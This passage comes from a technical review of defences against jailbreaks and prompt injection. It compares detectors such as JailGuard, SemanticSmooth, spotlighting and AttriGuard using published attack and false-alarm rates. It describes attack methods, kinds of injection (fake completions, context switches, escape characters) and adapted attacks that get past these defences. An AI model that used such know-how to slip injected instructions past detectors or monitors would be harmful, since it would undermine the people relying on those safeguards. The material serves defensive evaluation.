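The different pool contained random insertion, random deletion and synonym replacement. Synonym replacement probably caused most of the drop in performance, because it had the lowest accuracy of the eight operators when used alone and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of ordinary prompts.

Every mixture had higher recall than targeted insertion, even the one that drew from all eight operators at random. That mixture caught 83.50% of the attacks, while the eight operators averaged 77% when used separately. Variety therefore seems to raise recall even without tuning. Tuning mainly improved precision, and without it all three random mixtures were less accurate than targeted insertion. A developer who lacks the resources to tune a mixture on a new model might do better to start with targeted insertion alone.

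There is little evidence from other models. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reimplemented JailGuard with all eight text operators but tested it on pictures together with text, so the poor results don't show how the text mixture performs on its own.

### Where the mixture goes wrong

The tuned mixture misclassified 1,386 of the 10,000 prompts. In about 975 (70%) of these cases, at least one of its three operators would have classified the prompt correctly on its own. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the random selection of operators. An ordinary question may get eight similar answers when every copy is punctuated, and likewise when every copy is translated, but the answers to punctuated copies may differ enough from the answers to translated copies to trigger a false alarm when the two are mixed.

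Mixing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because targeted insertion alone made 1,527 errors, more than the mixture. If translation and punctuation insertion both misclassify a prompt and targeted insertion classifies it correctly, the analysis counts the mixture's error as one that better selection could have avoided, even though the error may come from the two operators that were wrong.

JailGuard would reach 95.89% accuracy if it always used an operator that gives the right verdict. No real system can expect to match this, because knowing which verdict to trust amounts to knowing whether the prompt is an attack. The figure is more useful as a measure of how much the operators' errors overlap. All three operators were wrong on the same prompt 4.1% of the time, about eight times the roughly 0.5% expected if their errors were independent, so some prompts are hard for all of them.

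Besides open-ended requests, these include mildly harmful requests close to the limit of what the model refuses. In one example, someone who claims to be writing a story asks how a character could smuggle valuables across a border. The model treats this as an ordinary question and answers every variant, so there is no disagreement to detect. A fourth operator wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't rely on wording that an edit could break.

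### Choosing operators to suit the prompt

SemanticSmooth, the voting defence by Ji and colleagues, has seven operators meant to preserve meaning, including translation into French. The researchers tested each operator alone, a uniform mixture that picks one of the seven at random for each copy of the prompt, and a small neural network that picks operators based on the prompt.

The table gives PAIR's success rates on Vicuna for the same 50 harmful requests as the French tests. The last column is the share of ordinary questions on which GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

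| Operator | PAIR, fixed prompts | PAIR, adapted | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 76% | 86.9% |
| Correct the spelling and grammar | 52% | 68% | 81.9% |
| Put the verbs in the past tense | 50% | 62% | 79.9% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 48% | 56% | 74.5% |
| Translate into French | 46% | 72% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 64% | 76.0% |
| Convert to Markdown formatting | 34% | 44% | 60.1% |
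| Summarise | 28% | 38% | 63.1% |
| Uniform mixture | 44% | 58% | 68.2% |
| Network's choice | 20% | 34% | 84.4% |

The uniform mixture performed almost exactly like the average operator, as the formula for a vote predicts. The seven operators averaged 43% against fixed prompts and 58% against adapted ones, and the mixture scored 44% and 58%. Mixing operators at random therefore gave SemanticSmooth no advantage over the average operator on Vicuna.

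The network can do better because its probabilities depend on the prompt. It consists of an existing language encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and one added layer that turns those numbers into seven probabilities. Ji and colleagues trained it to maximise

E[−JUDGE(F(T(x′)))] + E[CORRECT(F(T(x)))],

where x′ is an attack prompt, x is an ordinary one, T is the chosen operator and F is the model. JUDGE is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, so refusing an attack earns a point. CORRECT is 1 for a right answer to an ordinary prompt and −1 for a wrong one. The training scored one altered copy at a time instead of the result of a ten-copy vote, which made it cheaper. It used 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and a set of ordinary instructions, none of which appeared in the tests.

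For attacks, the network mostly chose summarising and Markdown formatting, the two operators that stopped PAIR best. For ordinary prompts, it tended to choose spelling correction and the past tense, which change little. Even light edits can distort a prompt. In one example, the past-tense operator turned a request to write a film review into a sentence beginning "Wrote a detailed review". Summarising the same request dropped the requirement that the review be in English.

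Choosing an operator for each input mainly benefits ordinary users. Summarising every prompt is nearly as safe as letting the network choose, since the two differed by two requests out of 50 under adapted PAIR attacks. But summarising cut the share of preferred answers from 86.9% to 63.1%, while the network cut it only to 84.4%. The network also did well against AutoDAN, which it had not seen in training. With the network, AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna was 26% with fixed prompts and 42% when adapted, compared with 100% and 90% without a defence. The loss in quality was greater on Llama 2, where the share of instructions followed correctly fell from 44.7% to 31.1%.

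In effect, the network is a detector that sets how heavily to edit each prompt. If it misclassifies an attack as an ordinary request, it will probably select a light edit such as spelling correction, which let 68% of adapted PAIR attacks succeed when used alone. If it misclassifies an ordinary request as an attack, the user gets an answer to a summary of the request. The network was trained on 150 prompts and may make both mistakes more often on text unlike them.

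### Stacking one edit on another

A defence can also apply several operators to the same copy. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first damage the text and then repair it:

1. A program makes several copies of the prompt and applies random character or word edits to each.
2. The program rewrites each damaged copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven operators, chosen uniformly or by a trained network.
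3. The model answers the rewritten copies, and a majority vote decides whether to accept the request.
4. If the vote accepts it, the system returns the model's answer to the original question. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

The second step is meant to restore normal text, since a model can misread damaged words. In one example, a user asked for a letter entirely in lower case. The model used capitals when it received the damaged prompt but followed the instruction when it received the rewritten one.

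Rewriting a prompt after editing it could undo the edits. Lin and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the edits affect only a few words while the rewrite works from the whole prompt. This is plausible when the rewrite is a summary, but spelling correction, another of the seven operators, could restore much of the original text.

The researchers also ran SemanticSmooth, so their results are a later check on its learned choices. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last row, which shows how often Vicuna followed ordinary instructions correctly. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

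| Test | No defence | SemanticSmooth, uniform | SemanticSmooth, network | Stacked, uniform | Stacked, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, PAIR | 98% | 42% | 22% | 36% | 20% |
| Vicuna, PAIR adapted | – | 48% | 28% | 40% | 22% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo | 80% | 56% | 44% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5, PAIR | 32% | 26% | 14% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, AutoDAN-Turbo | 60% | 52% | 46% | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 56% | 28% | 24% | 22% | 12% |
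| Vicuna, instructions followed | 38.1% | 25.2% | 35.4% | 30.5% | 36.7% |

The 42% and 22% for PAIR on Vicuna are close to the 44% and 20% that Ji and colleagues reported, although the two teams used Vicuna models of different sizes. The network again had the advantage in usefulness. Both forms of SemanticSmooth were much weaker against AutoDAN-Turbo, and more than half of that attack's successes on Vicuna remained even with the network.

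Stacking helped in most of these tests, but usually by less than learned choice did. On Vicuna with fixed PAIR prompts, adding random edits lowered attack success by 6 percentage points for the uniform mixture and 2 for the network. Switching from uniform choice to the network lowered it by 20 points without stacking and 16 with it. GPT-3.5 was an exception, as stacking cut PAIR's success from 24% to 12%.

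Random edits alone were a much weaker defense than the full method. With character and word edits but no rewriting, GCG's success rate was 7.2% on Vicuna and 10.3% on Qwen2.5, slightly below the 8.6% and 12.0% under SmoothLLM. With the network's rewriting but no random edits, it was 2.2% and 2.4%, and with the full defense it was 0% and 1.0%. Character edits worked better against GCG and word edits worked better against PAIR, so the first step chooses between them at random.

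The "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a bound on the vote. For N copies, the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy defeats the attack with probability

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and a 95% target, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89, but an exact count of the possible votes shows that about 0.70 is enough. A developer also can't use the bound to find α for a new attack. Lin and colleagues explain why stacking should help by assuming that an attack breaks after k changes and that the rewrite makes some of them, leaving fewer for the random edits. But a rewrite can also reverse changes, and a persuasive prompt may not break after any fixed number of changes.

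### Newer models and other combinations

Pratap and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth against their 100 fluent jailbreaks on six newer open-weight models. The mean attack success rate rose from 13.33% without the defence to 16.00% with it. On Granite 4.1 the rate rose from 56% to 62.5%. If the four models that had refused every prompt still did, the mean implies that the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to about 33.5%. The researchers had predicted that SemanticSmooth would fail in this way if every rewritten copy kept the prompt's harmful intent. The rise in the mean is small, but the results give no sign that rewriting in several ways protects these models from such prompts.

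*Blind, Not Weak* tested a version that only summarises, so its results don't show how a mixture of operators would perform. It disguised each request in eleven encodings, and at least one encoding still worked for 81% of requests with five copies and 83% with ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit came from stopping the program-code template.

The order in which defences are combined can also affect how well they work. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, combined defences that add text to a prompt without changing the user's words. Adding a safety reminder reduced attack success by 18.1% on average across five attacks, and adding examples of refusals reduced it by 12.1%. Putting the examples before the reminder reduced it by 30.5%, compared with 21.9% for the opposite order. The stronger order also lowered answer quality more, by 13.9%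 instead of 9.7%. With a third modification added to the weaker order, attack success fell by 27.6% and answer quality by 17.6%.

These are relative reductions, measured on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and none of the added texts is a mutation operator. Still, they show that combining defences in sequence can have effects that can't be predicted from their separate scores. In the same study, two filters that screen the prompt without altering it reduced attack success by 86.7% and lowered answer quality by 9.6%. For direct jailbreaks, a developer with room for one more component would probably gain more from a filter like these than from another layer of added text.

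## What the operators do to injected instructions

Most tests of combined operators used jailbreaks, where a defence can succeed by making the model refuse. But injected instructions often ask for nothing that a model would refuse. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is ordinary when the account's owner types it but an attack when the owner's assistant finds it on a web page. The paper also describes accidental injections, in which a model acts on instructions written for a human reader.

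An injection needs no special wording and can be one short, polite sentence in plain English. For example, an instruction to end a summary with a certain slogan means the same with a stray comma in it, and translation usually preserves its meaning.

### Eight variants of one message

Suppose a company uses a model to sort messages into "Spam" and "Not spam". An advertiser sends an offer of cheap watches and adds a line telling the model which label to return. JailGuard makes eight variants of the message and compares the answers, with three possible outcomes:

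| Variants in which the injection works | Answers | Verdict | If the filter then reads the original message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | "Not spam" eight times | Passes | The advert reaches the inbox |
| Three | "Not spam" three times, "Spam" five times | Flagged as an attack | The check stops the message first |
| None | "Spam" eight times | Passes | The injection is intact, so the advert may reach the inbox |

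If each edit breaks the injection with probability α, the chance that the eight answers disagree is

1 − α⁸ − (1 − α)⁸.

The chance of detecting an injection is 34% when α is 5%, 99% when α is 50%, and 34% when α is 95%. The detector therefore misses injections as often when the operator nearly always breaks them as when it hardly ever does. The application can avoid this problem by using one of the eight answers it already has instead of sending the original message. With α at 95%, that answer would be right about 95% of the time.

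Very short answers can also be hard for JailGuard to tell apart, because it turns each answer into an average of its word vectors, and "Spam" and "Not spam" share a word. If the vectors for "not" and "spam" were unrelated and equally long, the two answers would have a similarity of 0.71. One differing answer among eight triggers the alarm only if its similarity to the others is below about 0.75, so the margin is small. A developer whose application returns a fixed set of labels could instead check whether the labels match.

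### Five kinds of injection

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 2,000 injections in JailGuard's test set, all aimed at GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, into five kinds. A plain injection appends an instruction to the text. A fake completion adds a made-up answer so the original task seems finished. A context switch tells the model the task has changed. An escape-character injection uses characters such as line breaks to set the instruction apart. A combined injection uses several of these techniques.

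The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that JailGuard flagged with each operator. The last column gives false alarms on the 6,000 ordinary prompts. The number of prompts of each kind is calculated from the published percentages.

| Operator | Plain (256) | Fake completion (419) | Context switch (291) | Escape characters (317) | Combined (717) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
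| Punctuation insertion | 44.5% | 65.2% | 74.9% | 60.3% | 95.1% | 8.1% |
| Random insertion | 41.8% | 70.2% | 73.2% | 59.9% | 96.9% | 11.3% |
| Random deletion | 55.1% | 72.3% | 72.9% | 66.6% | 94.4% | 12.9% |
| Random replacement | 56.3% | 79.2% | 79.4% | 67.5% | 98.2% | 17.2% |
| Targeted insertion | 50.0% | 69.2% | 74.6% | 65.0% | 97.1% | 11.6% |
| Targeted replacement | 59.4% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 73.2% | 96.1% | 19.5% |
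| Synonym replacement | 62.1% | 74.7% | 69.4% | 66.2% | 92.1% | 27.5% |
| Translation | 59.8% | 77.8% | 68.7% | 78.9% | 95.5% | 20.7% |
| JailGuard's mixture | 76.6% | 78.3% | 80.4% | 70.0% | 99.3% | 13.8% |

Plain injections were the hardest to detect for each single operator, perhaps because they contain little for an edit to break. Combined injections, which are easily disrupted, make up more than a third of the set. Without them, recall on injections falls from 84.6% to 76.4% for the mixture and from 73.9% to 62.0% for punctuation insertion.

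Synonym replacement scores highest of the single operators on plain injections, probably because a short instruction has few words and changing one can change the request. But its many false alarms suggest that the score is inflated. Subtracting each operator's false alarm rate from its score on plain injections leaves 35 points for synonym replacement, 36 for punctuation insertion and 42 for random deletion. By this rough measure, synonym replacement is one of the weakest operators. The mixture has 63 points left, so using a variety of edits seems to matter far more on plain injections than which single edit is used.

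### Detectors that wait for a refusal

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences that don't compare answers. One paraphrases the prompt, one separates the outside data from the instructions, one adds a reminder to behave responsibly, and one uses a language model to judge whether the prompt is an attack. The figures for jailbreaks and injections are pooled from the published results.

| Method | Jailbreaks flagged | Injections flagged | False alarms |
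|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60.4% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| Separating data from instructions | 61.0% | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Safety reminder | 79.6% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Language model as judge | 98.6% | 77.0% | 37.6% |
| JailGuard's mixture | 87.6% | 84.6% | 13.8% |

Paraphrasing detected 32.85% of all attacks, and nearly all of those it detected were jailbreaks. It flagged a smaller share of injections than of ordinary prompts, so a flag was not evidence of an injection.

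This doesn't mean that 95% of the injections survived paraphrasing, because an injection that breaks without causing a refusal raises no alarm either. Anyone who wants to replace the original prompt with a paraphrase needs to know how often the model then does its intended task. The same applies to separating data from instructions, which aims to stop injections from working and would raise no alarm when it succeeded.

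### Marking the untrusted text

A developer usually knows which part of a prompt came from outside, because the application fetched it. An operator can therefore change the email or web page and leave the user's request alone. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft call their version of this idea spotlighting. They change the outside text in a recognisable way, then use the system prompt to describe the change and tell the model never to obey anything in text changed this way.

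The simplest form puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so a sentence might read "The^museum^opens^at^ten". This resembles punctuation insertion, but it marks every space and the model is told what the marks mean.

The researchers tested both on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task, so a summary that merely mentioned the keyword did not count. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, start and end symbols cut the success rate by about half, while datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% in summarisation. In question answering, the rate with datamarking was 8.0% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.0% on GPT-4. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests.

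An attacker who learns the symbol could try to imitate it, so Hines and colleagues recommend generating a new marker for every call and varying where the marks fall. An attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing a marker of k characters drawn from a set of N. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities.

Later tests showed much less protection. In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that marking cut attack success on GPT-4o from 36.8% to 13.8% for questions about tables, but only from 26.0% to 22.7% for news summaries. They describe their version as adding boundary characters, so it may be closer to start and end symbols than to marking every word. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested spotlighting on agents. Averaged over four attacks, success rose with spotlighting from 16.9%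 to 18.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 15.5% to 14.1% on Llama-3.3-70B.

Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting helps, but their intuition is that the marks tell the model where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper, points to a different cause. Google's version inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Experiments that varied the design indicated that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection, while mostly preserving the quality of summaries. The Google researchers expect it to work less well in some languages.

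If Google's explanation is right, marking works mostly by disrupting the text and, like other character edits, should protect less as models improve. Randomised retokenisation might then weaken the same injections, but its protection should shrink in the same way.

### Encoding the untrusted text

The strongest form of spotlighting converts the outside text to Base64 and instructs the model to decode it while doing its task, so an attacker's sentence no longer looks like an instruction. Hines and colleagues report that this reduced attack success on GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.0% in summarising and 1.8% in question answering.

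GPT-3.5-Turbo also did very badly on ordinary tasks with encoded text, so some of that protection may have come from its inability to read the document. GPT-4 handled most of the same tasks well. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and they advise against simple letter substitution because an attacker who knew the scheme could prepare for it.

Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues tried to recover the lost ability by combining three readings of the outside text:

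1. The model answers once with the text in plain form, once with it in Base64, and once with each letter shifted three places along the alphabet (a Caesar cipher).
2. If the task is to choose a label, the program adds up the probabilities that the three answers give to each label and returns the label with the highest total.
3. If the task is to write something, the model receives the three answers, presented as coming from three different people, and writes a final one.

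Adding the probabilities in the second step can favour the right answer both when the text contains an injection and when the model decodes the text poorly. If an injection makes the plain reading 90% confident in "Not spam" but the two encoded readings each give that label 10%, the correct label, "Spam", wins by 1.9 to 1.1. If the text is instead a hard question with two possible answers, and the model can't decode it well, the plain reading might give the right answer 90% and the encoded readings, which are close to guessing, 40% and 45%. The right answer still wins, by 1.75 to 1.25. The method will probably fail when the model confidently misreads encoded text.

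The results on GPT-4o were:

| Measure | No defence | Base64 | Caesar | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, emails | 12.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Attack success, tables | 36.8% | 1.4% | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, news summaries | 26.0% | 5.7% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| Score, exam questions | 79.9 | 64.9 | 48.5 | 75.5 |
| Score, mathematics in five languages | 53.1 | 5.2 | 14.2 | 52.0 |
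| Score, English to German translation | 49.6 | 14.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 |

With Base64 alone, GPT-4o lost nearly all its ability in mathematics. The older GPT-4's exam score fell from 83.0 to 44.6, but its reading comprehension and its judgement of film reviews did not get worse. Hines and colleagues may therefore have found a more favourable result for GPT-4 because their tasks included those two and no mathematics.

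The mixture did not always give the best protection. On GPT-4, attacks succeeded less often against the Caesar cipher alone on three of four kinds of text, though the cipher cut the mathematics score from 38.6 to 7.3. On the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B, attacks succeeded 5% to 8% of the time against the mixture and 1% to 6% against Base64 alone, compared with 29% to 37% without a defence. The mixture costs 3.46 times as much as an undefended call, but the three readings can run in parallel. All 50 kinds of attack came from a fixed benchmark, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it. Hines and colleagues also advise against ciphers like the Caesar shift.

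### Altering text for agents that act

For an agent, the outside text is the output of its tools, such as emails, files and search results. The agent copies details from that text, so if rewriting damages an account number or file name, a correct action can become a wrong one. He and colleagues found that, with no attack present, an agent using GPT-4.1-mini completed 61.8% of tasks when it acted only on rewritten outputs, compared with 70.6% when it worked from the originals and used the rewritten text only for checking.

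JailGuard runs every variant, which is unsafe for an agent whose actions have real effects. A request to pay a bill could produce eight payments. Running variants also gives an attacker more chances. If an injected payment instruction works on 20% of edited copies, the chance of at least one payment rises from 20% with one run to 83% with eight, and JailGuard would detect the disagreement only after the money had gone. Restricting the runs to read-only tools is not fully safe either, because a request for a web page can carry private data in its address.

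The runs must therefore stop when the agent proposes an action. In long tasks, two harmless runs may also do the same things in a different order, so that their histories no longer match after several steps. Comparing whole runs would wrongly flag this difference as an attack.

### Comparing proposed actions

AttriGuard, the system by He and colleagues, checks one step at a time:

1. The agent reads the original tool outputs and proposes one or more tool calls, which the system holds back.
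2. A smaller language model rewrites the outputs. It turns structured data into prose and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The same agent runs again on the rewritten outputs, with the same record of its earlier actions. The system never executes the calls from this second run.
4. A proposed call goes ahead if the second run contains the same call. If only the tool matches and the details differ, another model judges whether the call fits the user's task.
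5. Otherwise the system blocks the call and returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent carries on.

The rewriting should preserve facts the agent needs and remove most of the pressure to act. He and colleagues define the influence of the outside text on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c),

where p is the probability that the agent proposes c after reading the original outputs, and p⁰ is the probability if those outputs still gave information but could not steer it. A call that falls from 90% to 1% has a CE of about 4.5, which suggests that the outside text caused it. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call appears again.

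He and colleagues ran AttriGuard on AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. They used 92 user tasks and 882 pairings of a task with an injected goal. For adapted attacks they took a sample of 61 pairings and gave a search program a description of the defence, feedback on what it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each. The results on Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Success of four fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
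|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | – |
| PromptArmor | 54.3% | 0.5% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 54.3% | 0.3% | 82.0% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.0% | – |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

PromptArmor has a language model delete injected instructions from the outside text. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and attributes any tool call that still appears to an injection. CaMeL plans its steps before it reads any outside text, which makes it safe but inflexible. With AttriGuard, the agent completed nine more of the 92 tasks than it did undefended, but results varied between runs, so part of that difference may be due to chance.

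Under adapted attacks, with 500 attempts per pairing, the attack success rate rose to 90.2% against MELON and stayed at 6.6% against AttriGuard, or four of 61 pairings. This gap means that rerunning an agent gives little protection by itself, and that the choice of what to alter matters a great deal. For this test, AttriGuard used a stronger rewrite than it had against the fixed attacks, also weakening any reasons the text gave for acting. On Llama-3.3-70B, adapted attacks succeeded 9.8% of the time. In every success, the injected goal could pass for a reasonable step in the user's own task, so the second run proposed it too.

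The extra run roughly tripled the average time per task on both models, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini. The strength of the rewriting also matters. When the smaller model only turned structured data into prose and left commands unchanged, one of the fixed attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini.

AttriGuard protects an agent's actions but not its text output, so it would not help the spam filter, whose only output is a label. He et al. also exclude tasks in which the user hands over control completely, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", because whoever can edit the file then decides what the agent does.

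Long tasks produce more false alarms because each call is checked separately. If each check wrongly blocked 2% of harmless calls, a task with 18 calls would have at least one wrongly blocked about 30% of the time. On the travel tasks, which needed up to 18 calls, Llama-3.3-70B completed roughly 20% fewer with AttriGuard than without it. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it.

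## Preserving meaning against disrupting attacks

AttriGuard rewrites the text an agent has read only to check a proposed action. The agent itself works from the originals, because it completed fewer tasks when it acted on rewritten text. Every defence that alters its input has the same problem, since an edit strong enough to break an attack may also change what an ordinary user asked. If the edit removes "without" from "List hotels under £100 without a pool", the user gets a useless answer. The defence can't leave such prompts unaltered, because it can't identify which prompts are attacks.

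Heavier editing breaks more attacks but also does more damage to ordinary requests. Robey and colleagues point out that a defence could stop any attack by changing every character of the prompt, but the model would then receive only nonsense.

### Lower quality or false alarms

How a defense affects users depends on which text the model finally answers. If it answers an altered copy, as it does under substitution and in SmoothLLM's vote, every user gets a lower-quality answer. If the altered copies serve only for detection and the model then answers the original, most users only wait longer, and the rest get an undeserved refusal or warning because of a false alarm.

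A user whose request the system blocks knows it and can rephrase. If a request for hotels without pools loses the word "without", the user gets a fluent list of hotels with pools and may not notice the error before booking one. A false alarm is therefore often less harmful than a changed meaning when a person is at the keyboard, but it can halt an automated process that nobody is watching.

### What JailGuard's operators catch and interrupt

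Zhang and colleagues reported each operator's precision and recall on 4,000 attacks and 6,000 ordinary prompts, from which the false alarm rate can be calculated. JailGuard's mixture of operators had a recall of 86.10%, so it flagged 3,444 attacks. Its precision was 80.58%, so it flagged 4,274 prompts in total. The other 830 were ordinary prompts, which gives a false alarm rate of 13.8%. This agrees with the paper's separate report that the mixture judged 86.17% of ordinary prompts correctly.

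The last column shows what share of alarms would be real if one prompt in 100 were an attack. The target model was GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| Operator | Recall | Precision in the test | False alarm rate | Real alarms at 1 attack in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion | 65.7% | 84.3% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Targeted insertion | 79.2% | 82.0% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Translation | 83.4% | 72.8% | 20.7% | 3.9% |
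| Synonym replacement | 79.3% | 65.8% | 27.5% | 2.8% |
| JailGuard's mixture | 86.1% | 80.6% | 13.8% | 5.9% |

Synonym replacement and translation are poor choices on their own. Synonym replacement catches the same share of attacks as targeted insertion but raises more than twice as many false alarms. Translation catches fewer attacks than the mixture and raises 50% more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues explain that both operators subtly change the meaning of words and sentences, so the answers to altered versions of a harmless prompt diverge.

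Synonym replacement can change a prompt's meaning. In one published example, it took synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, and turned "hypothetical story" into "supposititious fib". If a parent asked for a bedtime story, the model could give very different answers to copies of the prompt that asked for a story and copies that asked for a fib.

The remaining choice, among punctuation insertion, targeted insertion and the mixture, depends on how much damage a missed attack would do. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks. Moving from punctuation insertion to targeted insertion would catch about 13 more attacks and interrupt about 340 more ordinary users, or 25 for each extra attack caught. Moving from targeted insertion to the mixture would catch seven more attacks and interrupt about 32 more ordinary users for each one.

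### When attacks are rare

Four in ten prompts in JailGuard's test were attacks. Zhang and colleagues included more ordinary prompts than attacks to imitate real use, but real services probably see a far smaller share of attacks.

If one prompt in 100 is an attack, the mixture would flag 86 of the 100 attacks in a batch of 10,000 prompts. It would also flag 13.8% of the 9,900 ordinary prompts, or about 1,369. Only 86 of its 1,455 alarms would be real, which is about 6%. In general, if a share π of prompts are attacks,

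share of alarms that are real = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where R is recall and F is the false alarm rate. Half of the mixture's alarms would be real only if F fell to 0.87%, about a sixteenth of its measured value. A service with a million prompts a day would interrupt about 137,000 ordinary ones at the present rate, too many for human reviewers to check.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) also notes that ordinary prompts far outnumber jailbreaks, so it evaluates detectors at false alarm rates as low as 0.1%. Its main detector, a 3-billion-parameter model retrained every week on recent prompts, caught more than 99% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, if one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, about half of the detector's alarms would be real.

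Screening prompts with a detector like this first could also make JailGuard more practical. Out of 10,000 prompts, the detector would pass about 99 attacks and 99 ordinary prompts to JailGuard, so only 198 prompts would need the eight extra calls to the model. JailGuard would then flag about 85 of those attacks and 14 of the ordinary prompts, so 86% of the final alarms would be real. It would miss about 14 attacks that the first detector had caught. These estimates assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since a strange but harmless prompt may well trigger both.

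### Whose prompts raise the alarm

A detector's average false alarm rate can be very different from the rate a particular user sees. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four wordings of the instructions for one prompt-based detector. The wording that caught 93% of the instructions hidden in outside text flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall, but 40.6% of those from one public collection of instructions. It also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails, which would make it useless for a mail assistant. The most cautious wording lowered the overall rate to 1.4% but caught only 11% of the hidden instructions.

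One false alarm can end an agent's whole task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* estimated how many tasks each detector would stop in AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment. ProtectAI v2 had a 30.1% false alarm rate on tool outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of the outputs and would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation. A detector with JailGuard's 13.8% false alarm rate would stop about 77% of tasks that required ten checks, if its errors were independent.

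The detectors ranked in roughly the same order on both agent benchmarks, so a developer can learn something useful by measuring false alarms on harmless data like the data the application will read.

Zhang and colleagues found that harmless prompts that look harmful easily set off both JailGuard and other detectors, so people with legitimate questions about alarming subjects are also affected more than others. A safety-trained model sometimes refuses such a prompt and sometimes answers it, and JailGuard treats the disagreement as a sign of attack. If the model answers every copy, JailGuard can let through a prompt that another detector would flag. For example, a language model acting as judge flagged an ordinary request for a list of red wines to go with steak, apparently because of the word "bullets" in "a./b./c. as bullets".

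In 2025, Wang and colleagues measured this effect for SmoothLLM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They reported the results on a scale from 0 for the detector with the most false alarms to 1 for the one with the fewest. SmoothLLM scored 0.49, and Llama Guard scored 0.95 when it screened the model's answers. The worst detector flagged 22.1% of the prompts, so if the best flagged almost none, SmoothLLM flagged about 11% and Llama Guard about 1%.

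### What answering the altered text costs

In 2024, Yung and colleagues tested their three-language round-trip translation on 500 school mathematics problems. GPT-4 solved 435 (87.0%) in their original wording and 357 (71.4%) after translation. The researchers call the impact low because GPT-4 kept more than 80% of its original performance, but its share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 13.0% to 28.6%.

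Mathematics problems are a hard test because changing one word can change the answer. Casual questions should keep their meaning better in translation, but contracts and medical instructions may be as sensitive to small changes as mathematics problems. Yung and colleagues used only one translation service and warn that results could differ with other translators and harder problems.

Character edits similarly reduce accuracy. Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on PIQA, a two-choice test of practical common sense. Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence and 70.3% with it, using 20 copies of each prompt and patch edits to 5% of the characters. Guessing scores about 50%, so Llama 2 lost roughly a quarter of its lead over guessing. Vicuna fell from 77.4% to 71.9% under the same settings.

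Swap edits, which spread changes throughout the prompt, cut Llama 2's score to 64.3%. Patch edits leave most of the sentence unchanged, which helps ordinary users but also made them the weakest of the three kinds of edit against suffix attacks.

Accuracy also depended on the number of copies. With two copies instead of 20, Llama 2 scored only 58.0% on PIQA under patch edits. More copies probably help because the answers to several damaged versions of a multiple-choice question can outvote one wrong answer. When a user asks for a letter or an essay, SmoothLLM returns its answer to a single damaged copy, so extra copies are unlikely to repair the damage.

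Robey and colleagues also describe the scores on OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, as particularly close with and without the defence. Llama 2 scored 33.8% undefended and 25.6% with 20 copies and 5% patch edits. Guessing would score 25%. The gap looks small because the undefended model already scored poorly, but the defence removed nearly all of its advantage over guessing.

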